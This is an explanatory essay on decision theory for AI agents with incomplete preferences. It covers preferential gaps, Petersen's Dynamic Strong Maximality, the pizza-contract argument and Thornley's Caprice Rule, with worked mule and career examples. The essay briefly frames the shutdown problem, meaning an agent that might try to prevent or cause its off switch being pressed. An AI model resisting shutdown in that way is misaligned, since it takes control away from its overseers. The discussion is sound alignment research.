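# Incomplete preferences in AI agents: does picking among equally acceptable plans avoid arbitrary choice or only postpone it?

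## What incomplete preferences are, and the two agents to be compared

An agent has incomplete preferences when it ranks some pairs of outcomes but not others. The orthodox theory of rational choice excludes such agents by assuming completeness, which means that, given any two outcomes, a rational agent either prefers one or holds them equally good. The mathematician Robert Aumann dropped this assumption in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), which developed a theory parallel to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard account of utility (a numerical measure of how much an agent wants an outcome). He doubted that completeness describes real people, and found it hard to accept even as a standard they ought to meet.

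An AI agent with incomplete preferences still has to act. A natural way to do so is to find the plans that no available plan beats, pick one arbitrarily just before acting, and carry it out. The obvious objection is that its designers could have made the same arbitrary choice earlier, by giving the agent a complete ranking before switching it on. If an agent built that way would behave the same, waiting gains nothing and only moves the arbitrary choice from the designers to the machine. Whether the two agents behave alike varies from case to case, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

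### Preference, indifference and the preferential gap

An agent's preferences can be defined using one relation, "at least as good as". The agent prefers A to B if it considers A at least as good as B but does not consider B at least as good as A. It is indifferent between them if it considers each at least as good as the other, and so ranks them exactly equal. If it considers neither at least as good as the other, it has a preferential gap between them.

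Indifference and a preferential gap are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. A test known as sweetening distinguishes them. Suppose a graduate has no preference between a career of work she would find meaningful (A) and one that would let her live near her family (B). The employer behind A then adds 500 dollars a year to the salary, making a better offer, A+. If she had been indifferent between A and B, she would now have to prefer A+ to B, since A+ is better than A and A is level with B. Many people in her position would like the extra money but still have no preference between A+ and B, which shows that they have a preferential gap between A and B.

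The test works because, if two things are equally good, anything better than one is better than the other, and anything worse than one is worse than the other. Bales, Cohen and Handfield define equal value this way in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. This need not hold when there is a gap between two things. The graduate has no preference between A+ and B, or between B and A, yet prefers A+ to A.

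*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) illustrates how wide a gap can be. Mira owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves both, for different reasons. If she is offered four matchsticks for two of her marbles, she cannot decide. She still cannot decide if the offer rises to five matchsticks, although she prefers five matchsticks to four. But if she is offered a hundred marbles for one matchstick, she happily agrees. So a gap covers only a range of exchange rates between two goods, and outside that range the agent has ordinary preferences.

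People like Mira must sometimes have a preference they haven't yet worked out, but Lederman thinks that for some people, some of the time, more reflection would reveal no hidden ranking. The word "indifferent" can also mislead. Someone who says "I'm indifferent, bowling or a picnic" may well not change her answer when the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents. As Bales and colleagues point out, she is then not indifferent in the decision theorist's sense. From here on, "indifferent" means ranking two options as exactly level.

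### Maximal and optimal options

An option is optimal when it is at least as good as every available alternative. It is maximal when the agent prefers no available alternative to it. The two are equivalent for an agent with complete preferences, because if it prefers no alternative to an option, that option is at least as good as all of them.

When preferences have a gap, an option can be maximal without being optimal. In the set {A, A+, B} from the career example, A is not maximal, because the graduate prefers A+ to it. A+ and B are both maximal, because she prefers nothing in the set to either of them. But neither is at least as good as the other, so no option in the set is optimal. An agent built to accept only optimal options could not choose from this set, whereas one built to accept maximal options could, provided it had some way to select A+ or B.

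Whether an option is maximal depends on which other options are available. If A+ is withdrawn, A becomes maximal again, because the agent does not prefer B to A. An agent that forgets which options it used to have can therefore end up worse off after several decisions, for example by falling into what decision theorists call a money pump.

### Decision trees, plans and completions

Most of what an agent does takes more than one step, and decision theorists draw such problems as trees. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) uses trees with three kinds of node. At choice nodes, the agent picks a branch. At natural nodes, the branch is outside the agent's control, and the agent can only assign probabilities. Terminal nodes are the outcomes.

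A plan specifies what the agent will do at every point it might reach in the tree. Suppose the graduate can accept A today or wait a month. If she waits, the employer either raises the salary or leaves it alone, and she then takes that employer's offer or takes B. She has five plans. One is to accept A today. The other four are to wait, and each specifies which offer she will take if the raise comes and which she will take if it doesn't. One of these is "Wait, take A+ if there is a raise, and take B if there isn't." In a tree without natural nodes, each plan leads to one definite outcome, so the agent can rank its plans just as it ranks outcomes, and "maximal" and "optimal" apply to plans too.

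A completion of an incomplete ranking is a complete ranking that keeps every strict preference and fills in the gaps. The graduate's one strict preference is for A+ over A, and B can go anywhere around it. That allows five completions:

- B above A+
- B level with A+
- B between A+ and A
- B level with A
- B below A

B is optimal in the top two completions, and A+ in all but the top one. A is optimal in none, because every completion keeps the preference for A+ over A. Not every set of preferences has a completion that is free of cycles. Petersen cites a 2010 result by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that such a completion exists exactly when no circle of "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict preference.

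### Why a designer might want gaps

An agent built to maximise a single number has complete preferences, whether or not its designer intended this. As Bales and colleagues note, the real numbers are fully ordered, so of any two, either one is larger or they are equal. Assigning a number to each outcome therefore cannot represent a gap, where the agent neither prefers one outcome to the other nor is indifferent between them. A designer who wants gaps has to create them deliberately, and needs a reason.

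The plainest reason is that some goods seem to have no correct exchange rate. To complete the graduate's preferences, a designer has to decide how large a raise would bring A up to B. Suppose the designer picks 3,000 dollars. Nothing in the graduate's values favours 3,000 over 2,900, but the agent will treat 3,000 as the correct figure. Bales and colleagues give a grimmer example, in which you can save either your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche. The government offers free grief counselling, which you would rather have than not, but only to people bereaved by floods. If you valued the two rescues exactly equally, the counselling would oblige you to save your father, which few people would accept. Completing the ranking by valuing one parent's life above the other's from the start is no more attractive.

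They add an argument from limited resources. There are infinitely many possible outcomes, and a finite agent can perform only so many computations, so it seems impossible for the agent to rank them all and keep the rankings coherent. They are writing about people, but any computer is finite too. I think this is a weaker reason for gaps than the argument about exchange rates, because a short formula can rank infinitely many outcomes without listing them.

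Another reason is that the people an AI system learns from may have incomplete preferences. Developers commonly train language models on comparisons in which a person must say which of two answers is better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the learning system, since she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. They conclude that the system should not assume her preferences are complete.

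The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that neither tries to prevent nor tries to cause its off switch being pressed. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a solution that relies on preferential gaps. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected to agents with gaps, Petersen answered them, and the exchange continued through 2024, with Jeremy Gillen and Tan Zhi-Xuan also taking part. Much of it concerns trammelling, in which a series of choices leads an agent to act as if its gaps had been filled.

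Gaps in preferences also create a problem when outcomes depend on chance. Lederman offers Mira a coin flip. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles; on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one matchstick and one marble. She values each good linearly (the tenth marble is worth as much to her as the fourth) and has no feelings about risk, so it seems she should prefer the flip to keeping what she has. Yet she prefers neither possible result to keeping what she has, so it is hard to see how she could want the flip. Lederman shows that the case for wanting it follows from Independence, the standard principle that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble at the same odds never changes how they rank. Defenders of incomplete preferences must either give up Independence in some cases or accept that Mira may prefer a gamble to what she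 has without preferring any of its possible results.

An agent with complete preferences of the same linear kind avoids the difficulty. Let a matchstick be worth m and a marble b, both positive. The heads prize is worth 4m − 2b and the tails prize 4b − 2m. Their sum, 2m + 2b, is positive, so at least one prize must be better than no change, and wanting the gamble is not odd.

### Picking and choosing

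An agent picks between A+ and B, in the sense used in *Picking and Choosing*, a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. We choose when a difference in our preferences determines what we take, and we pick when we have no reason to take one thing rather than another, as when shoppers take one of several identical soup cans from a shelf. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, suggests that picking has much to recommend it because it is easier and simpler.

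Their examples are cases of indifference, such as picking between soup cans, where it doesn't matter which one you take. This report also uses "picking" for gaps, where the outcome can matter. The graduate who picks between A+ and B will live one of two quite different lives, and having no reason to favor either doesn't make them interchangeable.

A pick need not be random. In his review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, Pettigrew describes her interest in decisions about how to decide, such as a standing rule of always taking the left-hand can. A shopper who follows that rule doesn't prefer the can she takes, since she would take the other one if the cans were swapped. An observer who infers a preference from her consistent choices is therefore mistaken. Some tie-breaking rules also have good reasons behind them. The presumption of innocence settles what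 a court does when the evidence is balanced, and legal systems fix it in advance because judges who picked case by case would treat defendants unjustly. So deciding in advance how to break a tie doesn't always hide an arbitrary choice.

### Agent I and agent C

The two agents being compared have the same strict preferences. Agent I (for "incomplete") keeps the gaps in its preferences. When it faces a decision tree, it discards any plan that it likes less than another available plan. Just before acting, it picks one of the remaining plans, and then carries it out. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, is stricter because it also discards any plan that the agent likes less than an earlier alternative.

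Agent C, for complete, receives a completion of the same preferences before it starts work. Where the designer can't judge how to rank B, they might toss a coin, placing B above A+ on heads and below A on tails. Agent C then takes whichever plan is optimal. Neither agent will take A while A+ is available, and any difference between them must come from the gap in the original preferences. Agent C's ranking must be a true completion for the comparison to be fair, since otherwise the two might differ simply because their preferences conflict.

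There is something arbitrary in both agents, the coin in one and the pick in the other. Three questions bring out whether it matters where the arbitrary part sits:

- Would an agent with complete preferences behave the same? This can mean the same on one occasion, or the same across everything the agent might have faced, and the second is much harder to satisfy.
- Who or what makes the arbitrary pick, and when? It could be a designer with a coin, the training process, a random number generator inside the agent, or the person the agent works for.
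- Does the pick bind later choices? The designer's coin binds agent C in every later comparison between the two careers. Agent I might pick A+ today and B when the same offers come round next year, unless the rule it follows, or what it has already done, prevents it.

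## One pick between two plans: "it could have chosen otherwise"

The simplest case has one decision and two plans. A hungry and thirsty mule stands five metres from a bale of hay and five metres from a bucket of water, which lie in different directions. The mule has a preferential gap between them. It picks one arbitrarily and sets off, and once an onlooker sees which way it is walking, she can tell where it will end up.

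Sami Petersen and Eric Chen tell this story in a part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that they wrote together. They are responding to the worry that setting off fills the gap in the mule's preferences, since a mule on its way to the hay acts just as one that prefers hay to water would. They don't find this troubling. They wanted the mule to pick its plan arbitrarily, which it did, and now it is only carrying out that plan.

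The onlooker's confidence depends on the mule sticking to its plan. Suppose that the hay and the water lie in opposite directions, and that the mule tosses a fair coin after every metre to decide which way to take the next one. It still reaches each of them half the time, but this random walk covers 25 metres on average instead of five. When the mule is two metres closer to the hay, the onlooker can be only 70% confident that it will end up there. The dithering mule and the steady mule have the same gap in their preferences. The steady mule is predictable because it carries out its plan, not because it has gained a new preference. If the mule minds the extra walking, Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), forbids the dithering, because a direct walk to the same bucket was available at the start and was better.

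### Permissible, mandatory and chosen

Petersen and Chen take their main distinction from the philosopher Richard Bradley. His paper *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) separates the choices that an agent's preferences permit, the choices that they make mandatory, and the choice that the agent actually makes. In the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen defines an option as permissible if it survives the agent's decision rule, and as mandatory if it is the only option that does.

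Suppose hay and water are both permissible for the mule, neither is mandatory, and it chooses the hay. If the water bucket were empty, the hay would be mandatory. The mule would walk to the hay in both cases, so an observer who saw only the walk could not tell which case it was.

Bradley concludes that an agent's preferences can explain why she did not take some option, but usually can't explain why she took one permissible option over another. That explanation has to come from elsewhere, such as the way someone framed the problem, an option that happened to stand out, or a social convention. In a computer program it might be the order of a list. Bradley also concludes that we can infer little about an agent's preferences from one choice. If someone takes a banana when she could have had an apple, her preferences allowed the banana, but they may have allowed the apple too. Economists often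 infer that people have complete preferences from the fact that they always choose something when they have to. Bradley thinks this inference fails whenever more than one choice is permissible.

Petersen and Chen apply this to agents that choose plans. When an agent chooses between options it can't compare, they require only that each was permissible at the outset. They call the agent's actual pick "immaterial". A plan covers every contingency, so picking one settles everything the agent does afterwards. The later steps can't trammel the agent any further than the initial pick did, and that pick was free because the agent's preferences equally permitted the other plan. They conclude that the agent is untrammelled.

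Petersen warns in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that sceptical readers may reject this treatment of agents that know their decision tree, because it rests on a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

### Three senses of "could have"

The conclusion depends on the claim that the mule could have gone to the water. That claim has at least three meanings:

- **The preferences permit it.** The mule prefers nothing on offer to the water.
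- **The mechanism would do it with another random seed.** A seed is the number from which a computer's random number generator starts, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Change the seed, leave everything else alone, and the mule goes to the water.
- **It happens in some share of repeated trials.** Put the mule back in the same spot a hundred times, and on some of them it goes to the water.

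Bradley allows more than one reading. He describes permissible options as those that "could be chosen". In a theory of how people ought to choose, this means they could permissibly be chosen, while in a theory of how people do choose, it means they could in fact be chosen. The seed and the repeated trials are two ways of making the second reading precise.

Depending on how an agent breaks ties, it may satisfy only some of the three senses. Suppose an engineer builds a robot mule with a preferential gap between hay and water. She programs it to list its maximal plans in alphabetical order and carry out the first. The mule could have chosen otherwise in the first sense, because its preferences permit the water, but not in the other two. No random number enters into the decision, so another seed would change nothing, and the mule goes to the hay in every one of a hundred trials.

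Other designs give other combinations. In each row of this table the robot has just gone to the hay.

| Robot mule | Do its preferences permit water? | Would another seed have sent it to the water? | Does it go to the water in some repeated trials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a gap; takes the first plan alphabetically | Yes | No | No |
| Has a gap; draws a new random number each time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
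| Has a gap; restarts its generator from the same seed each time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has a gap; alternates between hay and water | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ranks hay and water exactly level; draws a new random number each time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prefers hay; always takes it | No | No | No |
| Prefers hay; a random fault sends it the wrong way one time in ten | No | Yes | Yes |

The robot that ranks hay and water exactly equal has complete preferences, and it could have chosen otherwise in all three senses. So being able to choose otherwise doesn't show that an agent has a gap in its preferences. The sweetening test could distinguish this robot from the one that has a gap and picks using a random number, but only by giving them a different choice, with slightly better hay.

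The alphabetical robot and the one that prefers hay do the same thing in this problem, and may do so in many others, since the alphabetical rule picks hay whenever hay and water tie. A rule of always going left, like that of the shopper who takes the left-hand can, would be easier to detect, because swapping the bale and the bucket would change the robot's choice. With the alphabetical rule, the engineer made the arbitrary pick herself when she wrote the code, and she might as well have written a ranking.

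A random pick can also be settled earlier than it seems. An ordinary random number generator is deterministic once it has its seed. If the engineer sets the seed at the factory, she fixes the result of a pick that the robot will make months later, even though nobody has worked out what it is. The result is left open at the factory only if it depends on some later input, such as a seed taken from the clock or from electrical noise in the hardware.

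Petersen and Chen's argument needs only the first sense, because whether an option is permissible depends on the agent's preferences and not on how it breaks ties. In a later comment, Petersen says that an agent with two permissible options might always take one, always take the other, or switch back and forth. The argument is therefore very general, but an agent can count as untrammelled even if it would take the hay every time.

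### Does all the trammelling happen at time zero?

John Wentworth, who had argued alongside David Lorell against agents with preferential gaps, raised a closely related objection in the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, though he called it tentative. As he understood DSM, the agent somehow picks one of several candidate plans at time zero, and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If that is right, Petersen's proposal hasn't prevented trammelling. It "just frontloads all the trammelling", so that it happens in the first instant instead of building up over many choices.

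Wentworth supported this with a parallel to the usual fear, which is that an agent's preferences will drift towards completeness as it makes one choice after another. Not knowing in advance which complete preferences the agent will end up with does not stop the drift, so it would be a poor reason to deny that this is trammelling. Wentworth thought that Petersen and Chen had used the same reasoning about the moment when the agent picks its plan. He had the shutdown button in mind, and for that purpose he did not think he cared whether an option was mandatory or merely the one the agent actually chose.

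Petersen answered that he uses "trammelled" differently, to mean that repeated choice shrinks the set of options permissible for an agent. To show that a pick doesn't complete the agent's preferences, he went back to a single choice from A, A+ and B, where the agent's preferences have gaps in the same places as the graduate's. Suppose the agent takes B. We can't conclude that it prefers B to A+, because it might take A+ if we offered it the same three options again.

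We also can't conclude that the agent is indifferent between B and A+. Petersen mentions this second half of the argument without spelling it out, but it follows from the sweetening test. If the agent were indifferent between B and A+, it would have to prefer B to A, since it prefers A+ to A. But it has a gap between B and A as well.

Petersen treats the choice of a whole plan at time zero as another single choice of this kind. The agent doesn't have complete preferences when it picks, and the set of plans that were permissible at the start doesn't change. He concludes that nothing has been frontloaded.

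This reply depends on the claim that the agent might take A+ the second time. An agent that tosses a coin might, but one with a fixed tie-break that favours B will take B again. Anyone who assumed that it prefers B to A+ would predict its behaviour correctly every time this choice came up. Petersen can still correctly say that the agent's preferences permit A+, but that doesn't answer Wentworth, who was asking about behaviour.

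Wentworth's objection is also limited, because in a single choice, any maximal option the agent takes is one that some agent with complete preferences would also take. The mule now looks like an animal with complete preferences, but that doesn't show it has changed. It would look that way whichever maximal option it picked, and whether or not the gap in its preferences would affect its later choices.

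The two of them are using different definitions, and the definitions give different verdicts on the same mule:

| | Wentworth | Petersen |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is trammelled when | it behaves as if it had complete preferences | repeated choice has shrunk the set of options that are permissible for it |
| To find out, look at | what the agent does after the pick | what was permissible before the pick |
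| A mule that has set off for the hay | Trammelled from time zero | Not trammelled, since water was permissible too |
| A robot that breaks every tie in favour of hay | Trammelled from the moment someone switches it on | Not trammelled |
| An agent for which earlier choices have made hay mandatory | Trammelled | Trammelled |

Petersen's post starts out closer to Wentworth's definition than his later comments are. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he describes the concern as being that agents following DSM will eventually behave like agents with complete preferences. He also concludes that no implicit completion can represent the choices that DSM leads to. An argument about permissibility can't establish this conclusion for the mule, since "hay above water" represents its one choice. If the conclusion is true, it has to be true of agents that face more than one choice.

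Wentworth later restated his objection in terms of revealed preferences, the preferences an observer can infer from an agent's choices. An agent following DSM feeds one set of preferences into its decision rule, but its choices may reveal a different set. Wentworth asked whether a gap in the first set leaves a gap in the second. Petersen replied that choices rarely reveal preferences in full. When outcomes are uncertain, a choice depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences, so an observer has "one equation in two unknowns". He thinks we should care about the underlying preferences because we want to predict what the agent will do next. An observer who sees it take A over B and infers that it prefers A may predict its next choice wrongly. This is a good reason to care about a gap, but only if the agent will choose again.

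### Picking late or fixing the preferences early

A year after Petersen's post, the same disagreement came up in a Twitter exchange about what designers gain from gaps. On 3 September 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan announced *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a preprint written with Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton. It argues, among other things, that an AI agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility (the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability). The argument draws on work by Elliott Thornley and Petersen. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen reproduces the exchange that followed and says he thinks Thornley's and Petersen's arguments are completely mistaken.

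Gillen first argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences would choose to fill them if it could. Tan did not accept this. The argument requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own future decisions, and Tan thought the agent could instead plan in advance to go for A+ or for B. Tan thought DSM captured that kind of planning while leaving the gaps in place, but was not completely sure.

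Gillen's impression was that an agent following DSM, at least one that sticks to its plans, acts exactly like an expected utility maximiser with completed preferences. He asked Tan for a counterexample. Tan referred him to Petersen's discussion of trammelling, and Gillen said that Petersen and Chen's section was consistent with his view. The agent arbitrarily picks one of the plans that lead to a maximal outcome. An agent with complete preferences could have acted the same way, and Petersen calls the first agent untrammelled only because it "could have" picked differently at the beginning.

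Gillen thought this kind of incompleteness was useless. If the designers are happy with each of several complete sets of preferences, they can pick one arbitrarily and build an agent that has it. DSM lets the AI make the same arbitrary choice just before it starts acting.

Tan partly agreed, saying that perhaps one can represent an agent following DSM as having complete preferences once it has committed to a plan. But Tan thought those preferences would have to rank something other than trajectories, and expected the difference to show up when the agent doesn't know whether someone will shut it down. Gillen replied that he had been assuming preferences over final outcomes, as the standard theory does. If an agent may have preferences over whole trajectories, he said, incompleteness is of little use, because designers can get any behaviour they like without it.

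A plan that depends on the weather shows why he would think so. Suppose the mule plans to go to the hay if it rains and to the water if it stays dry. No ranking that simply puts one above the other produces this plan. But whole trajectories include the weather, so a ranking of them can put hay above water in the rain and below it in the dry. With enough distinctions like this, some complete ranking will fit almost anything an agent does.

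This helps Gillen less than it seems to. If a fine enough ranking fits any behaviour, we learn nothing about an agent with gaps in its preferences by finding a ranking that fits it. To be informative, his claim must be about a ranking of the outcomes that the designers care about, described no more finely than they would describe them. The original mule meets this stricter requirement, because it walks to the hay and "hay above water" accounts for everything it does. Tan gave no reason in the exchange to prefer a late pick to an early one in a problem this simple.

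The argument leaves open how often the designers will be happy with each of several complete rankings. In the mule's problem, they only have to be happy with the hay and happy with the water. But a ranking installed in an agent governs every choice the agent will ever make between those goods. An owner may not mind which of them the mule goes to this afternoon, and still not want a mule that always puts hay first. Gillen's recipe assumes that she is happy with each ranking, not just with each plan.

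### Two coins

We can check Gillen's point with numbers in the one problem where it is most clearly right. Agent I keeps the gap in its preferences between hay and water. When it sees them, it tosses a fair coin and goes to the hay on heads and the water on tails. Agent C's designer tosses a fair coin while building it. On heads she makes it rank hay above water, and on tails she makes it rank water above hay.

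Agent I goes to the hay with probability 1/2. Agent C goes to the hay if and only if the designer's coin landed heads, so its probability is also 1/2. Once both coins have landed heads, both agents go to the hay with probability 1.

Watching the two agents doesn't help to tell them apart. Suppose a visitor meets one of them, thinks it equally likely to be either, and sees it walk to the hay. The probability that it is agent I is now (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2, the same as before.

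The match requires both coins to have the same odds, and a designer could easily get this wrong. The graduate's preferences in the career example have five completions. Suppose the designer picks one at random, and the agent tosses a fair coin if A+ and B are tied. B ranks first in one completion and ties with A+ in another, so the agent takes B with probability 1/5 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 3/10, and A+ with probability 7/10. Agent I tosses a fair coin between its two maximal options, so it takes B half the time. To match it, the designer has to toss her coin between two particular rankings, such as one with B above A+ and one with B below A.

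The designer can always find suitable rankings if there are finitely many options and the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z, and likewise for "at least as good as"). Every maximal option is then ranked top in at least one completion, and the designer can give that completion the same probability that agent I gives the option. So in a single known problem, whatever odds agent I uses, choosing complete preferences in advance can produce the same behaviour with the same odds.

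The equivalence depends on three assumptions. One is that the agent makes the choice only once. If the mule meets hay and water again tomorrow, agent I can toss its coin again, while agent C must still follow the designer's one toss.

Another is that the designer knows all the options. She can rank hay against water only if she has anticipated that the agent will meet both. If the agent finds turnips, which she never considered, her coin toss doesn't determine how they rank.

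The last assumption is that no information arrives between the designer's toss and the agent's. Suppose a vet examines the mule between the two tosses and finds that it badly needs water. Agent I will go to the water if it can take the vet's advice. Agent C will go to the hay half the time, unless someone changes its ranking.

Anyone who can read the result of the designer's toss in agent C's ranking on Monday knows where C will go on Friday. A stable hand could use this to skip filling the bucket, and the owner could check the ranking and correct it before it did any harm. If agent I tosses a real coin on Friday, nobody can know its choice beforehand, so the owner can't correct it in advance and the stable hand can't take advantage of it.

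## A trade that can leave the agent worse off: when an earlier pick binds a later one

Unlike the mule, which had to pick only once, an agent that chooses several times can do what its preferences allow at every step and still end up with something worse than it could have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes this as a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice in a series seems to serve a person's concerns well but the series as a whole doesn't. A money pump is a sequence of trades built to produce such a loss. A standard argument for complete preferences is that agents with gaps in their preferences are vulnerable to money pumps.

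### Two small trees

Suppose the graduate holds offer A, the meaningful job, and can swap it for B, the job near her family. If she swaps, the first employer makes her a new offer, and she either takes it or keeps B. In the sweetening tree, the new offer is A+, which pays 500 dollars a year more than A. In the souring tree, it is A-, which pays 500 dollars a year less than A. She prefers A+ to A and A to A-, and has a gap between B and each of A+, A and A-.

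| Tree | Plan | Outcome | Beaten by | Maximal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetening | Keep A | A | Swap, then take A+ | No |
| Sweetening | Swap, then take A+ | A+ | Nothing | Yes |
| Sweetening | Swap, then keep B | B | Nothing | Yes |
| Souring | Keep A | A | Nothing | Yes |
| Souring | Swap, then take A- | A- | Keep A | No |
| Souring | Swap, then keep B | B | Nothing | Yes |

If the graduate looks only one step ahead, she sees the same first choice in both trees, between A and B, and has no preference. In the sweetening tree she may keep A, although she could have had A+. In the souring tree she may swap A for B and then, again with no preference, swap B for A-. She ends up with the job she started with at 500 dollars a year less, without ever having chosen against a preference.

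Nothing compelled her to make those trades. Petersen distinguishes non-forcing money pumps like these, where the agent's preferences merely permit each step towards a sure loss, from the worse, forcing kind, where its preferences compel each step. He proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent can avoid every forcing pump without looking ahead, provided that it knows what each option leads to and that no circle of "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict preference. This result doesn't protect the graduate, because both of her trees are non-forcing.

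A simple habit won't protect her either. If she always keeps what she has unless she prefers the new offer, she keeps A in both trees, which is fine in the souring tree but a mistake in the sweetening tree. If she always swaps when she has no preference, she gets A+ in the sweetening tree but A- in the souring tree.

### The pizza contract

The habit of keeping what you have is central to the best-known argument that AI agents won't retain their gaps. Wentworth once held that an agent with gaps could follow this habit without being exploited, but Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) set out the argument that changed his mind. They claim that an agent with gaps has an incentive to commit in advance to more complete preferences, because it will do better even by its current preferences.

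In their example, the two of them share a pizza and value the toppings differently:

| Utility to | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

From time to time someone offers them a randomly chosen pizza in exchange for the one they have. They accept only if both prefer it, so each has a veto. Taken as a single agent, the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has a gap between anchovy and each of these. This is the sweetening pattern, with mushroom as A, pepperoni as A+ and anchovy as B. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair therefore can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

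So they sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on trades from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking: sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether John and David both gain depends on which offers are common. Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with probability 1/2 each, and get a single offer of pepperoni (probability 3/4) or anchovy (probability 1/4). If both give up their vetoes, David is worse off, because the pair trades away anchovy more often than it gains it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. Here, John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/3.

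| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John gives his up; David does so with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the last row, the chance of anchovy is the same as at the start, and the whole 1/8 chance of mushroom has moved to pepperoni. Both of them gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can gain this way whenever it prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. They conclude that only a utility maximiser's preferences are stable, since any other agent would want to change its preferences. If they are right, agent I has a reason to toss the designer's coin itself and become agent C.

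The argument assumes an agent that thinks ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia" and admit that it looks odd in a single agent. They suggest it makes more sense if the foresight comes from a designer or a training process and the agent only trades.

### Planning instead of vetoing

Thornley replied that the veto is only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, and proposed another, the Caprice Rule. An agent that follows it won't make a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result that is at least as good by each of its utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. If John and David know that an offer of pepperoni will follow an offer of anchovy, the rule keeps them from staying with mushroom, so they get the benefit of the contract without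 signing it.

The contract in the numerical example is a plan that specifies what the pair will do with each pizza and each offer. An agent that plans before the first pizza arrives can therefore adopt the contract and carry it out. It never has to trade against a preference, because the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. The plan applies only until the meal ends, whereas a new ranking would apply to every later pizza.

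Thornley posed a dilemma for the argument that gaps are unstable. If an agent looks ahead, it can avoid dominated outcomes by following the Caprice Rule. If it doesn't, it won't know that it missed A+, so missing it gives the agent no reason to change its preferences.

A designer can look ahead on behalf of a short-sighted agent, but Thornley showed that completing the agent's preferences may not help her. Suppose the agent will face one of two sweetening trees, each with probability 0.5. In the first, it misses A+ if it takes A at the first step, and in the second, it misses B+ if it takes B. If the agent takes A with probability p, the chance of a dominated outcome is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so making the agent always take A or always take B doesn't help. If the A+ tree has probability 0.6 and the B+ tree 0.4, an agent that always takes B does better, but it still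 gets a dominated outcome 40% of the time. To improve on that, the designer has to build an agent that looks ahead.

Wentworth answered that looking ahead isn't enough, because a real agent seldom knows which trades it will be offered. He suspected that rules like Thornley's work only because small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley responded by treating the unknown offers as a lottery. If an offer of A+ will follow B with probability 0.5, and the agent expects to accept it with probability p, then swapping A for B gives it a 0.5p chance of A+ and otherwise B. The agent compares this lottery with A and takes whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, neither choice is dominated. This works as long as the agent has probabilities for the offers it might get.

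Thornley conceded that even if an agent has no incentive to fill the gaps in its preferences, it may have no reason to keep them. If the agent comes to prefer B to A, it will take B whenever it has to choose between them, which its present preferences already allow.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality, step by step

Petersen's rule is a more general form of the same idea. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Richard Bradley proposed in 2015. At each choice node, an agent following DSM does this:

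1. It lists the plans that are still available.
2. It strikes out every plan that it likes less than another on the list.
3. If it is indifferent between a remaining plan and one that it has struck out, it strikes out the remaining one too, and repeats this until nothing changes.
4. It strikes out every plan that it liked less, at an earlier node, than some other plan available then.
5. It picks any plan that is left.

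The third step matters only if the agent's preferences are intransitive. If they are transitive, anything that beats one of two equally good plans also beats the other, so the second step has already removed both.

If the agent's preferences are transitive, a plan p available at node n is acceptable under the rule if the agent prefers no other plan to p among those available at n or at any node it passed on the way there. When the agent compares p with the plans that were available at an earlier node m, p includes the moves that took the agent from m to n.

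In the sweetening tree, the graduate rules out "keep A" at the first step because she prefers A+. Both remaining plans start with the swap, so she swaps. At the second step, A+ and B are both maximal, and no earlier option was better than either. She can take either, even if she had meant to take the other when she swapped.

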